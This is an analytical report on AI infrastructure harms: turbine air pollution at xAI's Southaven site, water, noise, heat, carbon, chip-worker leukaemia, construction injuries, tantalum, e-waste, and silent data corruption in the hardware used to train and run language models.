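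The researchers also looked for other explanations. A second satellite, with a different orbit and instrument, recorded a similar rise. Among 656 urban locations across the country, no other showed a change as far outside its normal variation. The extra NO2 increased as xAI added turbines, and it extended downwind. To produce it, two nearby power plants would together have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did. Building work in 2025, before the turbines arrived, had caused no detectable rise. This is strong evidence that the turbines polluted the local air.

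About 116,000 people, 76 per cent of them Black, live where the increase exceeded the study's threshold. Two-thirds of them live in Tennessee, whose officials did not authorise the turbines. The area has no official NO2 monitor, and the nearest recently active one, 25 kilometres away, reported no data for the first five months of 2026. Satellites measure the total NO2 in a column of air several kilometres high, not just the air at ground level, so nobody knows exactly what concentration these residents breathed.

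Local evidence is more limited and more disputed. The investigation *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (Chow, 2025) linked xAI's first Memphis site to surges in pollution. *Shelby Co. Health Department Questions Integrity of Community Air Monitoring Report Data* (Stephenson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the county health department questioned the data in a community monitoring report on South Memphis, while the report's researchers defended it as "valuable evidence" of chronic exposure. South Memphis also has an oil refinery, so even undisputed readings there would not show how much of the pollution came from xAI.

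### How much the turbines emit

Estimates of the fleet's emissions differ from one another far more than the satellite measurements of NO2 do, partly because they count different turbines. *Elon Musk’s Colossus 2 data center installed 59 natural gas turbines* (Morales, 2026) gives a figure for about half of those installed by July, while *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (Tom's Hardware) repeats an allegation about the whole site. The table converts the hourly figures to US tons (907 kilograms each) a year.

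| Source | What it covers | NOx per year |
|---|---|---|
| Permit for the permanent plant | Limit for 41 turbines with SCR | about 400 tons |
| NAACP complaint, reported by Stan | What at least 27 turbines could emit | about 1,700 tons |
| Qiang and colleagues | Engineering estimate, April to July 2026 | about 2,100 tons |
| Morales | About half of 59 turbines | 2,500 tons |
| Tom's Hardware | Alleged total for the site | over 5,000 tons |
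| Gauld and colleagues | Satellite estimate, after February 2026 | about 8,400 tons |

The two scientific studies' estimates of NOx emissions differ by a factor of four, even though both studies used TEMPO. Qiang and colleagues used the satellite to detect the pollution, but calculated emissions of 216 kilograms an hour from a list of the turbines, their emission factors and their running times. Gauld and colleagues calculated emissions from the plumes. They first tested their method on seven power plants with monitors in their chimneys and found that it underestimated emissions by a factor of 1.78, so they multiplied the Southaven result by 1.78 to get 870 kilograms an hour.

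The correction explains only part of the gap, because the uncorrected figure of 489 kilograms is still more than twice the engineering estimate. The seven test plants were also far from other large sources, whereas Southaven is on the edge of a city whose own pollution has to be subtracted. The engineering estimate has some independent support. Gas deliveries to the site imply 181 to 309 kilograms an hour in late summer, and tests of two similar turbines elsewhere found emission rates close to those used in the estimate. But those calculations would not account for turbines that emit more than the tested ones. Continuous NOx monitors in the exhaust stacks could resolve the discrepancy, but the temporary fleet does not have them.

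Gauld and colleagues also report that emissions were about 19 times what the March 2026 permit implies. That permit covers different turbines, so the comparison shows how much cleaner the permanent plant should be, not that xAI exceeded a legal limit 19-fold.

### Modelled deaths and the cost of preventing them

Qiang and colleagues ran their engineering estimate through a health model and calculated 4.4 premature deaths a year, valued at $49 million. A second model gave 6.0, and assuming a steeper relationship between particles and mortality raised the first estimate to about 8.5. If emissions were as high as Gauld and colleagues found, the estimate of 4.4 would rise to roughly 18. All these figures leave out ozone, particles emitted directly by the turbines and the effects of breathing NO2 itself, such as childhood asthma.

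Most of the modelled deaths occur far from the measured pollution. NO2 is highest close to the turbines, but NOx takes hours to form fine particles, and half of the deaths are more than about 150 kilometres away. Only 18 per cent are in Mississippi. The evidence of exposure is clearest for people in southern Memphis, but they account for only a small part of the estimated death toll. The estimate also excludes the harm most likely to affect them.

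Grid electricity would also have caused harm. Per megawatt-hour, the turbine fleet's NOx does about 3.6 times as much health damage as the grid's. When Qiang and colleagues added sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles, the fleet and the grid did about equal damage, because coal plants on the grid emit so much of both. With selective catalytic reduction (SCR), the turbines would be less harmful than the grid.

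Adding SCR to every turbine without it would prevent about 88 per cent of the modelled deaths. For a new turbine, the health benefits would take about nine or ten years to cover the cost, far longer than a temporary permit lasts, but over 30 years they would be about 1.5 times the cost. If Mississippi counted only the benefits to its own residents, they would never cover the cost. If a turbine moves between temporary sites, SCR could therefore appear not to be worth its cost at each one, even though fitting it at the start would have been worthwhile.

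### Water

Reports on data centres often confuse two measures of water use. Withdrawal is all the water a site takes from a river, aquifer or public supply. Consumption is the part it does not return, mostly because the water evaporates. A site that takes in 100 litres, evaporates 80 and sends 20 to the sewer has withdrawn 100 litres and consumed 80.

The heat a data centre produces roughly limits how much water it can evaporate for cooling. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, and one megawatt-hour is 3,600 megajoules, so a data centre that sheds all its heat this way consumes about 1,500 litres per megawatt-hour. A data centre running at 100 MW would consume about 3.6 million litres a day.

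Many sites evaporate water only in hot weather, so annual totals are misleading about peak demand. If the 100 MW site evaporated water at its full rate on only 60 days a year, its average over the year would be about 0.6 million litres a day, a sixth of what it needs on each of those days. Gardens and farms also usually need the most water in hot weather. In a dry region, the local utility must have enough pipes and reserves for the hottest week, so a data centre with a modest annual total can still force it to expand its system or restrict other customers.

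Sealed cooling loops with fans avoid most of this water consumption on site, but they generally need more electricity in hot weather. Some power plants also evaporate water, including those in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, so sealed loops can shift water consumption from the data centre to the power plant. This helps if the plant has plentiful water, but does harm if it draws on the same scarce river.

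### Noise

Cooling fans and chillers run day and night, and backup generators add bursts of noise during tests. Neighbours often describe a constant hum or drone. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid list measurements of 40 to 59 decibels in communities near data centres. The top of that range exceeds the 55 decibels that the EPA recommends as an outdoor maximum to prevent annoyance and interference with daily activities, but the whole range is well below the agency's 70-decibel guideline for protecting hearing.

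The 55-decibel guideline uses a day-night average that adds 10 decibels to noise between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. Because of this penalty, a steady hum scores higher than its actual level:

10 × log₁₀[(15 × 10^5 + 9 × 10^6) / 24] ≈ 56.4 decibels

A constant 50 decibels averages about 56.4 decibels over 24 hours when the nine night-time hours are counted as 60. A data centre that produces a constant 50 decibels outside a house would therefore exceed the guideline.

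Long-term noise is associated with poor sleep and heart disease, but most of the evidence comes from studies of other sources of noise, such as road traffic. Studies of data centres mostly measure noise at individual sites, so there are no national estimates of deaths from data-centre noise like those for air pollution. In Southaven, residents have brought a proposed class action over noise from the power plant. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'* reports that the two companies asked the court to dismiss several of the claims, saying they rest on "flawed legal theories".

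### Local heat

Cooling systems move heat from the chips to the outdoors. In 2026 researchers used satellite readings of land surface temperature to claim that data centres create heat islands, areas warmer than their surroundings. This is plausible right beside the cooling equipment but less so farther away. If a 100 MW data centre's heat spread evenly over everything within 5 kilometres, it would add about 1.3 watts per square metre, compared with around 200 from sunlight, averaged over day and night. A 1,000 MW site would add about 13, which is enough to take seriously.

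A more basic weakness is that the method measures land surface temperature, the temperature of roofs, roads and soil, which can differ by many degrees from that of the air people feel. Replacing a field with a large roof and a car park makes the surface hotter even if no servers are running, so a before-and-after comparison combines the effect of construction with that of computing. Researchers could separate the two by comparing data centres with warehouses of the same size, or a finished but idle building with the same building in use. Without such a comparison, satellite temperatures are weak evidence that waste heat from computing harms people nearby.

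### Carbon emissions

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is released, but the harm from NOx depends on who lives downwind, so reducing one harm does not necessarily reduce the other. Han and colleagues simulated moving computing work among one technology company's 13 US data-centre locations, assuming that each could use up to 50 per cent more electricity. Choosing locations to minimise carbon emissions cut them by 7 per cent but raised health costs by 3 per cent. Minimising health costs instead cut them by 26 per cent and reduced carbon emissions by only 1 per cent.

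Estimates of data centres' total carbon emissions vary widely. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid cite 2.5 to 3.7 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions, which seems too high. The United States is one of the largest data centre markets, and its data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023. Generating it from coal alone would have emitted about 170 million tonnes, or 0.3 per cent of the world total.

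Google's emissions were 51 per cent higher in 2024 than in 2019, and Microsoft has reported a 29 per cent rise since 2020, according to *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025). Schön and colleagues attribute Microsoft's rise largely to its expansion of AI infrastructure. Both companies' totals also include emissions from their other business.

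### One query and the total

Some writers stress how little energy a single chatbot query uses, while others point to the growth of the whole industry. If a short text query takes 0.3 watt-hours, it uses as much energy as a 10-watt bulb does in two minutes. Ten such queries a day would use 1.1 kilowatt-hours in a year, about what an average American home uses in an hour. Generating that electricity from gas would emit about 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide, roughly what a petrol car emits in two to three kilometres. Giving up such queries would therefore do very little to shrink a person's own carbon footprint.

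A billion people asking ten questions a day would use 1.1 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or about 125 MW on average. That is less than 1 per cent of what US data centres used in 2023, so short queries cannot account for most of the industry's demand. The rest goes to training, to heavier tasks such as making video or running agents for hours, and to ordinary computing. An accurate figure for the typical text query can therefore still give a poor idea of the total.

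Total energy consumption can grow even as each query uses less. If the energy per query halves and the number of queries triples, consumption rises by 50 per cent. Google's emissions rose despite better efficiency and larger purchases of renewable energy.

These claims are compatible. A tiny average footprint does not show that a particular site is harmless, because the average spreads the damage over all users while the exhaust stays near the turbines or drifts downwind. Nor does the pollution in Southaven show that asking a chatbot a question is environmentally harmful. The writers disagree about how fast demand will grow and how clean its power will be, and measuring a single query cannot settle either question.

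## Making, building and discarding the hardware

Data centres cause pollution and noise while they run. AI hardware can also harm people before that, in mines, chip factories and building sites, and afterwards, when operators throw it away. These all count as infrastructure harms because they would happen even if the models' outputs were correct. The evidence is mainly death records, accident files and waste forecasts, and very little of it separates AI hardware from other electronics.

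### Leukaemia among chip workers

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The factory repeatedly coats the wafer with a light-sensitive layer, projects a pattern onto it, etches some material away and deposits more. Schön and colleagues estimate that chip manufacturing uses about 500 chemicals. Some steps involve ionising radiation, and some solvents can contain traces of benzene, a known cause of leukaemia.

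The best-known illnesses are those of Samsung workers in South Korea. A 22-year-old woman who had worked in the company's chip plants died of leukaemia in 2007, and workers and bereaved families in five similar cases also went to court. The state's workplace-safety institute at first found no increase in leukaemia across the industry. In 2019 it concluded that blood cancers were related to chip work, according to *Health Status, Health-Related Factors and Work Environment in Korean Semiconductor Workers*. The institute cautioned that the cases were few and that publicity may have led doctors to find more of them.

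*Lymphohematopoietic cancer mortality among Korean semiconductor manufacturing workers* (Lee, Cho and Shin, 2023) followed 65,782 employees of one company from 1998 to 2015. It does not name the company, but places its first production line at Giheung, where Samsung makes chips. For each group of workers, the study calculated a standardised mortality ratio, which is the number of deaths observed divided by the number expected at national death rates for people of the same age and sex.

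Ten women who operated the production machines died of cancers of the blood and lymph system, a clear excess over the 3.9 expected. Eight of the ten had leukaemia. Office workers, engineers and managers had no significant excess. The table compares these results with those of two earlier studies that Lee and colleagues describe.

| Workers | Cause of death | Mortality ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
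| US wafer-fabrication workers, 1968–2002 | Leukaemia | 0.75 (0.34–1.23) |
| Women at 11 South Korean chip companies, 1998–2008 | Blood and lymph cancers | 1.56 (0.78–2.78) |
| Women operators at one South Korean company, 1998–2015 | Blood and lymph cancers | 2.59 (1.24–4.76) |
| The same women operators | Leukaemia | 2.92 (1.26–5.76) |

If the true rate were normal, ten or more deaths would occur by chance about 0.7 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues examined several job categories, which makes a chance finding somewhat more likely, but operators are the group in which harm from the production process should appear first. Studies that mix operators with office staff would dilute the effect.

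Comparing workers with the general population can also hide harm, because companies tend to hire healthy people. Women at the South Korean company died at 71 per cent of the expected rate overall, and men at 24 per cent. *Semiconductor Work, Leukemia, and Cancer Risk*, a review that pooled studies from several countries, found no significant link between chip work and cancer. It attributed the inconclusive result to this healthy-worker effect, poor comparison groups and a lack of exposure records.

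The excess is small in absolute terms. The study followed the women operators for a combined 267,371 years, including time after some had left the company. Six additional deaths over that time is about 2.3 a year for every 100,000 current and former operators. If the leukaemia ratio of 2.92 is exactly right, about five of the eight deaths would not otherwise have happened. But the ratio cannot identify which five, and a compensation claim concerns one person. Nobody measured what these women had breathed or touched, so the study cannot show which chemical was responsible, if any was.

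### Do the results apply to today's factories?

Working conditions in South Korean chip factories changed considerably around 2005. Lee and colleagues found no significant excess of leukaemia among women operators hired from then on, but found a ratio of 14.5 among those hired earlier.

That second figure is probably too high. Its 95 per cent interval, 5.8 to 29.9, implies seven deaths where about 0.5 were expected. The study's expected total for all women operators was 2.7 leukaemia deaths, so women hired later would have to account for the other 2.2, even though they were younger at any given date and had less time to fall ill. Seven of the eight women who died of leukaemia did start work before 2005, but the one death among later recruits is too few to show that newer factories are safe.

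The company's records also leave out anyone who left before 1998 and subcontractors, who may do some of the most hazardous work. Today's most advanced chips need more processing steps than those of 2005, and the factories that make them use different chemicals and protect workers better. Cancers caused by present conditions might take years to appear. The Korean results are therefore fairly good evidence that older factories harmed some of their workers, but weak evidence about whether the factories now making AI chips do the same.

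### Deaths and injuries on building sites

Official US statistics do not count deaths at data-centre sites separately. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) sorts deaths by industry, occupation and type of event, but not by type of building. Reports of individual deaths come from safety regulators, police and the press.

On 6 October 2025, an articulated truck struck and killed a 28-year-old subcontracted worker at a data center construction site near San Antonio, Texas, according to ENR's *Worker Identified in Fatal Turner Construction Data Center Accident*. Construction had begun two months earlier. A fatality rate for the site cannot be calculated without the number of hours worked there.

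More is known about Abilene, Texas, the flagship site of Stargate, a $500 billion project to build data centres for the AI company OpenAI. Chow (2026), in *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs*, drew on files from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator. They describe three serious injuries in 2025:

- In May a small excavator pinned a worker under its treads and broke both his thigh bones, his pelvis and an ankle.
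- A week later, glass panels weighing 635 kilograms fell on another worker's leg. The subcontractor told OSHA that its employees had been in a rush.
- In July a pipe jack slipped and knocked a worker off a ladder, breaking two bones in his lower leg.

OSHA proposed a $5,674 penalty for the excavator accident but withdrew it in a settlement. Emergency services had received 14 calls from the site since December 2024, some for illness rather than injury.

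A 61-year-old worker also died on the site in October 2025. The contractor said the death was unrelated to working conditions, but police were still awaiting autopsy results in 2026. OSHA told Chow it was unaware of the death. The national census excludes deaths from illness unless an injury led to them, so it would count this one only if the autopsy pointed to an injury.

Souders (2026), in *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene*, replied for Oracle, one of the companies behind Stargate. He wrote that there had been no work-related deaths in nearly 20 million hours of work. The average for US construction in 2024 was 9.2 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers, as Construction Dive reported. A full-time year is 2,000 hours, so the site had used about 10,000 worker-years:

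10,000 × 9.2 / 100,000 ≈ 0.9 expected deaths

An ordinary site of this size would have no deaths about 40 per cent of the time. Abilene would need about 65 million hours without a death before luck became an unlikely explanation. If the October death turned out to be work-related, the site's rate would be 10 per 100,000, close to the national average. The fatality record is therefore consistent with a site that is safer than average, typical or somewhat more dangerous.

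Injuries are more common than deaths, so they should be more informative. Souders said the site's rate of recordable incidents was about 2.5 times lower than the industry benchmark, but Oracle declined to give Chow the underlying data. Employers keep their own injury logs, and Chow cites a 2004 study estimating that US logs missed between 33 and 69 per cent of work-related injuries and illnesses. Underreporting affects the benchmark too, so it would exaggerate Abilene's advantage only if Abilene's logs were less complete than other sites'. If Abilene's logs missed 69 per cent of cases and the others missed 33 per cent, its actual rate would be only about 1.2 times lower. Workers at Abilene had signed non-disclosure agreements, which makes its logs harder for outsiders to check.

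The evidence from Europe has similar problems. In March 2026 an electrical tester at Google's site in Saint-Ghislain, Belgium, connected cables that his managers had told him were dead. The cables were live, and the arc burned 12 per cent of his body. He had skipped his protective suit because fetching it would have taken 15 minutes and people were waiting. McNamara and Daalder (2026) saw his hospital records and spoke to a witness for *Electrocutions, Intimidation and Wage Theft Haunt Europe’s Data Center Workers*. Belgium's labour inspectorate found no wrongdoing, though the tester says it never interviewed him. Unions in seven countries told McNamara and Daalder that they had trouble getting into some sites. Construction killed 776 people in the European Union in 2024, but that figure covers every kind of building.

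Data-centre sites may be more dangerous than other construction sites because the work is fast and the sites are crowded. ENR's *Data Center Building Boom Brings New Spotlight to Safety* describes labour shortages, high turnover and several general contractors sharing one site, which can make it unclear who is responsible for training. But large contractors may also have better safety staff than a small roof-repair firm. Determining whether data-centre sites are more dangerous would require data on injuries and hours worked at many sites.

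Data centres account for 2.3 per cent of US construction spending, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*. If they had the same share of the industry's 1,034 deaths in 2024, about 24 workers a year would die building them nationwide. This estimate is crude, and the true number may be lower, because data centres contain expensive electrical equipment and so probably need fewer hours of labour per dollar. The risk is concentrated in a few places. A union official told Fortune (2026) that data centres account for at least 40 per cent of his members' hours in central Ohio.

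### Tantalum from Congo

Tantalum goes into capacitors, small components that steady the voltage on a circuit board. The Democratic Republic of Congo is a leading producer, mostly from an ore called coltan. Schön and colleagues report that mining there, often done without a prior environmental assessment, clears forest, leaves pits that cause landslides and releases radioactive substances into local water. The European Union classes tantalum as a conflict mineral because the trade tends to finance human-rights abuses.

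A standard server contains about 0.3 grams of tantalum, so ten million servers would contain three tonnes. The world's mines produce roughly 2,000 tonnes a year. AI servers have more components than standard ones, but even if each contained ten times as much tantalum, ten million of them would use only 1.5 per cent of annual production. The AI industry may therefore depend on a mine with terrible conditions while buying a very small part of its output.

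### Electronic waste

A 2024 study by Wang and colleagues in *Nature Computational Science* was the first to estimate electronic waste from generative AI, which produces text and images. It projected a total of 1.2 to 5.0 million tonnes between 2020 and 2030, depending on how fast the technology spreads, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Generative AI expansion could create up to five million tonnes of e-waste*. The estimate covers processors, storage and power supplies.

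News reports often confuse this total with the annual figure. Asaf Tzachor, one of Wang's co-authors, told Frontline that waste could reach 2.5 million tonnes a year by 2030. In the highest scenario, half of the period's waste would then appear in its last year, so the total depends heavily on what companies buy in the late 2020s. According to *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), the world is on course to produce 82 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2030, so generative AI would account for at most about 3 per cent.

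How long a server stays in use matters just as much. *E-Waste-Bench*, a paper on sorting discarded data-centre parts by camera, cites Wang's finding that one extra year of use would avoid 62 per cent of the projected waste. In a fleet of constant size, going from three years to four would cut waste by only a quarter. The saving is larger in Wang's model because the fleet is growing fast. Suppose purchases double every year. If servers last three years, by the end of 2030 operators will have scrapped everything they bought up to 2027. If servers last four years, they will have scrapped only what they bought up to 2026, about half as much. Much of the saving is a delay, however, because the servers bought in 2027 still become waste in 2031.

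Tzachor told Physics World that waste could also exceed the projection if operators replace servers quickly to save on running costs, or if trade restrictions keep newer chips out of some countries. Operators there would need more machines to do the same work with less efficient chips.

A United Nations University report in June 2026 put AI's waste at up to 2.5 million tonnes a year by 2030. This matches Wang's upper estimate and may well be the same estimate repeated. According to UNRIC's *UN Scientists*, the report adds that low-income countries with few safeguards would process much of this waste. Tonnage alone is a poor measure of harm, because a discarded server does far more damage if someone burns its cables in the open than if a regulated plant recovers the metal. Only 22.3 per cent of the world's electronic waste was documented as collected and recycled in 2022. Neither estimate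 counts the people who might become ill from AI's share of the waste that isn't documented as recycled.

### How much belongs to AI?

AI's share of data-centre electricity is easily confused with the total, as coverage of the same UN report shows. The Mail & Guardian newspaper reports that data centres would use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, of which AI would use 40 per cent, or 378. The Australian Science Media Centre's *AI to chew through land, water and power by 2030, UN warns* attributes all 945 to AI, although an expert quoted on the same page objects to placing "the whole burden" on AI.

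Even with the right figures, how many of the 24 construction deaths estimated above are attributed to AI depends on the method. AI used about 20 per cent of data-centre electricity in 2025, according to the UN report, but its share of the growth in demand may be much larger. Schön and colleagues cite a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that worldwide data-centre demand will grow from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 in 2030, when AI will take 70 per cent of capacity. If AI's share was 15 per cent in 2023, it would account for at least nine-tenths of that growth.

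| Basis for AI's share | Share | US construction deaths a year assigned to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used in 2025 | 20% | 5 |
| Electricity forecast for 2030 | 40% | 10 |
| Capacity forecast for 2030 | 70% | 17 |
| Growth in capacity, 2023–2030 | 91–100% | 22–24 |

The numbers are only illustrative because they apply worldwide shares to American deaths. For construction deaths, the share of growth is the most sensible basis, because people die building new data centres and companies are building most of those for AI. Today's share of electricity use would suit a harm that comes from running all existing data centres. For waste, the relevant share is from the year operators bought the machines they are now scrapping.

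Harm from chip factories is hard to attribute to AI because one production line can serve many products. Suppose AI chips take up 10 per cent of a factory's wafers but bring in 40 per cent of its revenue, and its chemicals make ten workers ill. Dividing the illnesses by wafers assigns one to AI and follows the workers' exposure more closely, while dividing by revenue assigns four and better reflects who pays for the factory. The choice hardly matters for the leukaemia deaths in South Korea, because nearly all the women who died had started work before 2005, when AI accounted for almost none of the world's chip purchases.

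## Hardware faults that change what a model does

Chip factories ship some defective chips because their tests miss the defects. Many of these chips eventually crash, so the operator notices and replaces them. Others occasionally return a wrong number while the computer seems to work normally, a problem called silent data corruption. AI models depend on enormous numbers of calculations, so a wrong number can change a model's answer or, during training, the model itself.

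### How a chip gets a sum wrong

A processor runs on a clock that typically ticks more than a billion times a second. At each tick, the chip stores whatever values its circuits have reached. If one transistor is slightly slow, the correct value may arrive just after the tick, so the chip stores a wrong one. The delay may cause errors only when the chip is hot, the voltage is low or a calculation happens to use the slow circuit. According to *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026), such defects can arise during manufacturing, early in a chip's life or as its transistors wear out. A defect may affect a single circuit in one core, the part of a processor that carries out instructions, while the rest of the chip works correctly.

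A bit can also flip in memory that has no defect, for example when a particle strikes it. The error lasts only until the computer next writes to that location. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let it repair a single flip. It cannot correct a wrong result from an arithmetic circuit, because the result was already wrong when it was stored.

The damage depends on which bit changes. Many models use a 16-bit number format called float16, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent, which sets the number's scale, and ten for its digits. Flipping the last digit bit of 0.5 changes it to about 0.5005, which hardly matters, but flipping the top exponent bit changes it to 32,768. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, has eight exponent bits, so flipping the top one changes 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

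### How one wrong number spreads

Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose the input has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), one for each word, and the weights have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The chip multiplies each input row by each column of weights and adds up the products. The correct output rows are (19, 22) and (43, 50).

| Fault | Output rows | What is wrong |
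|---|---|---|
| None | (19, 22) and (43, 50) | Nothing |
| The chip gets 58 instead of 50 | (19, 22) and (43, 58) | One number |
| The input 3 becomes 7 | (19, 22) and (63, 74) | Everything about the second word |
| The weight 8 becomes 0 | (19, 6) and (43, 18) | One feature of every word |

The next layer of the model takes this output as its input, so even the single wrong 58 affects a whole row of that layer's output. The model can then use the damaged values when it processes later words. If it writes a wrong word, that word becomes part of the input for the rest of the answer. A changed weight can affect every answer until the operator reloads the model.

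In training, each chip also calculates gradients, which determine how much to adjust each weight. A wrong gradient changes the weights, and the change remains in the model after engineers remove the faulty chip. Groups of chips usually work on different data and average their gradients, so with 1,000 groups, an error in one shrinks to a thousandth of its size. Averaging does not help if the faulty chip returns "not a number" (NaN), the code for an undefined result, because any average that includes a NaN is also NaN.

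### How often chips corrupt data

Meta and Google drew attention to the problem in 2021 with the papers *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* and *Cores That Don't Count*. Both companies had found defects in individual chips that caused errors only at certain temperatures or levels of use, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). Software engineers had generally assumed that a faulty processor would crash. Meta found that about one machine in 1,000 was affected, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026).

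Google's later figures are similar. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that factory tests miss defects in about 5,000 of every million chips, at least ten times the industry's target. About 1,000 of those 5,000 corrupt data silently. Across 11 computing platforms, the rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, with no clear improvement in newer platforms. These are minimum figures because Google's own tests also miss some defective chips.

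Google also checked the work of AI accelerators that it knew were defective. While training models, these chips produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours of checking, or about one every 45 days for each chip.

If one chip in 1,000 corrupts data, a training cluster of 16,384 chips has about 16 that do. As a rough estimate based on the median error rate, these chips would together produce a wrong output every 67 hours, or about 19 in 54 days. The true number could be lower, because operators remove bad chips as they find them, or much higher, because the median doesn't reflect how often the worst chips produce errors.

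### Visible failures in training

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. About 78 per cent were due to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Across 16,384 GPUs, that rate is one interruption per 50,700 GPU-hours or so, which means a single GPU running alone would be interrupted about once in 5.8 years.

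Engineers noticed each of these failures because the job stopped, so the count is a poor measure of errors that let training continue. Meta attributed only six of the interruptions to silent corruption, or one every nine days. According to Ma and colleagues, Google has estimated that silent corruption occurs every week or two during Gemini training. Both figures include only corruption that engineers eventually found.

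*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta. The middle row of the table assumes eight GPUs per server, which is usual for this type of chip.

| Training job | GPUs | Time between stops | Chip-hours per stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 50,700 |
| Later Meta job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,500 |
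| Meta's figure for a larger cluster | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 |

Reliability per chip improved from the first job to the second but was much worse at 100,000 GPUs, so the number of chips alone does not explain the more frequent stops. A cluster of that size spans several buildings, and the extra network equipment may be part of the reason.

In the 32,000-GPU job, numerical problems, including silent corruption, caused 37 of 678 interruptions, or 5.5 per cent. The share for Llama 3 was 1.4 per cent, but the newer job's category is broader. All 37 came from just seven servers, so a bad machine can stop a job several times before engineers identify it. Finding the cause took engineers from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

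Other published failure counts are hard to compare with Meta's. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs. That would be one failure per 540 chip-hours, more than 90 times the Llama 3 rate, so ByteDance was probably counting much smaller events or more machines. ByteDance also detected 5,948 implicit failures, in which training went wrong without an error signal, but some of those may have been software bugs.

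A new type of chip can bring new faults. After Meta added AMD's MI350X accelerators to a fleet that had used only Nvidia's, engineers had to fix several problems, including silent corruption. The training-failure rate has since more than halved from its peak, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026).

### Training on faulty machines

In the most realistic experiment, Ma and colleagues used 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests for silent corruption. They trained identical models on each faulty server and a healthy one, with the same data in the same order. Healthy servers all gave exactly the same results, so any difference between a faulty server and a healthy one came from the fault.

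The researchers compared individual parts of the calculation and found wrong values on 12 of the 15 servers. On the worst server, 2.9 per cent of the values from one part were wrong, while on others fewer than one in a billion were. The errors often came in bursts. Even on the worst server, they changed the gradients by at most 5.1 per cent in a single step.

Engineers watch a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, for signs of trouble. In training from scratch, the loss on faulty hardware stayed almost identical to the loss on the healthy server, but the weights gradually drifted apart. This drift is not necessarily harmful, since shuffling the training data differently also produces different weights.

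The researchers then fine-tuned an existing model, giving it further training on question-answering tasks. Most of the resulting models were about as accurate as those from the healthy server, but one faulty server's model scored zero on a reading test where the healthy server's model scored 90.8 per cent. The failed model's loss had jumped near the end of training. Two other servers had similar jumps earlier, and their models recovered. The server that produced the failed model also produced normal ones on other tasks, so the timing of an error can matter as much as the defect.

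These faults were real, but the sample is small and includes only defects that the cloud company's tests could catch. Each faulty server also did all the work for its model, whereas in a large training run it would be one of thousands.

Tyagi and colleagues ran far more trials with simulated faults. They modelled defects in the circuits of Nvidia's H100 GPU and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then trained small GPT-2 language models from scratch on 16 GPUs, and on one of those GPUs they replayed patterns that the chip's own error detection would miss. They completed 7,664 runs. The table gives the results for the smaller of two model sizes. Its first column is calculated from the other two.

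| Number format | Quality within 1% of normal | Quality changed by more than 1% | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| 8-bit | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Runs in the 8-bit format crashed most often but almost never produced a damaged model that looked finished. A crash wastes money, but the developer knows about it, whereas a damaged model could go into use unnoticed.

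Tyagi and colleagues found that faults in up to 1 per cent of training steps had no measurable effect on a model's quality, but faults in 5 per cent or more could reduce it. They measured quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A normal run scored 28.54. When a fault occurred at every step, the median float16 run scored 28.58, but the worst 5 per cent scored above 192. Some models with nearly normal perplexity still did worse on tests of reading and reasoning.

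The researchers chose how often the faults struck, so the percentages in the table don't measure the odds that a real fault will ruin a model. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) reports similar jumps in loss, NaNs and lasting changes to weights in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, several times larger than GPT-2 but still small.

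### Faults while a model is answering

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit in each trial while three language models answered 13 sets of test questions. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by up to 4.25 percentage points on reasoning questions with fixed choices and 5.01 points on maths and programming tasks. Single models sometimes lost more, and one model's score on yes-or-no questions fell from 84.0 to 79.35 per cent, a net loss of about one correct answer in 18.

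Most bit flips do little harm because later layers tend to bring extreme values back into the normal range. Errors in the last three or four layers are less likely to fade because fewer layers follow them. In float16, flipping the top exponent bit did by far the most damage, reducing one model's score to 62.8 per cent, while flipping any other bit left the score above 80.

Huang and colleagues found bfloat16 more fragile than float16, but Tyagi and colleagues ranked it as more resilient. Their results probably differ because they measured different things. An enormous number can ruin a model's answer, but in training it often crashes the run. Tyagi and colleagues' ranking mainly reflects the quality of models that finished training.

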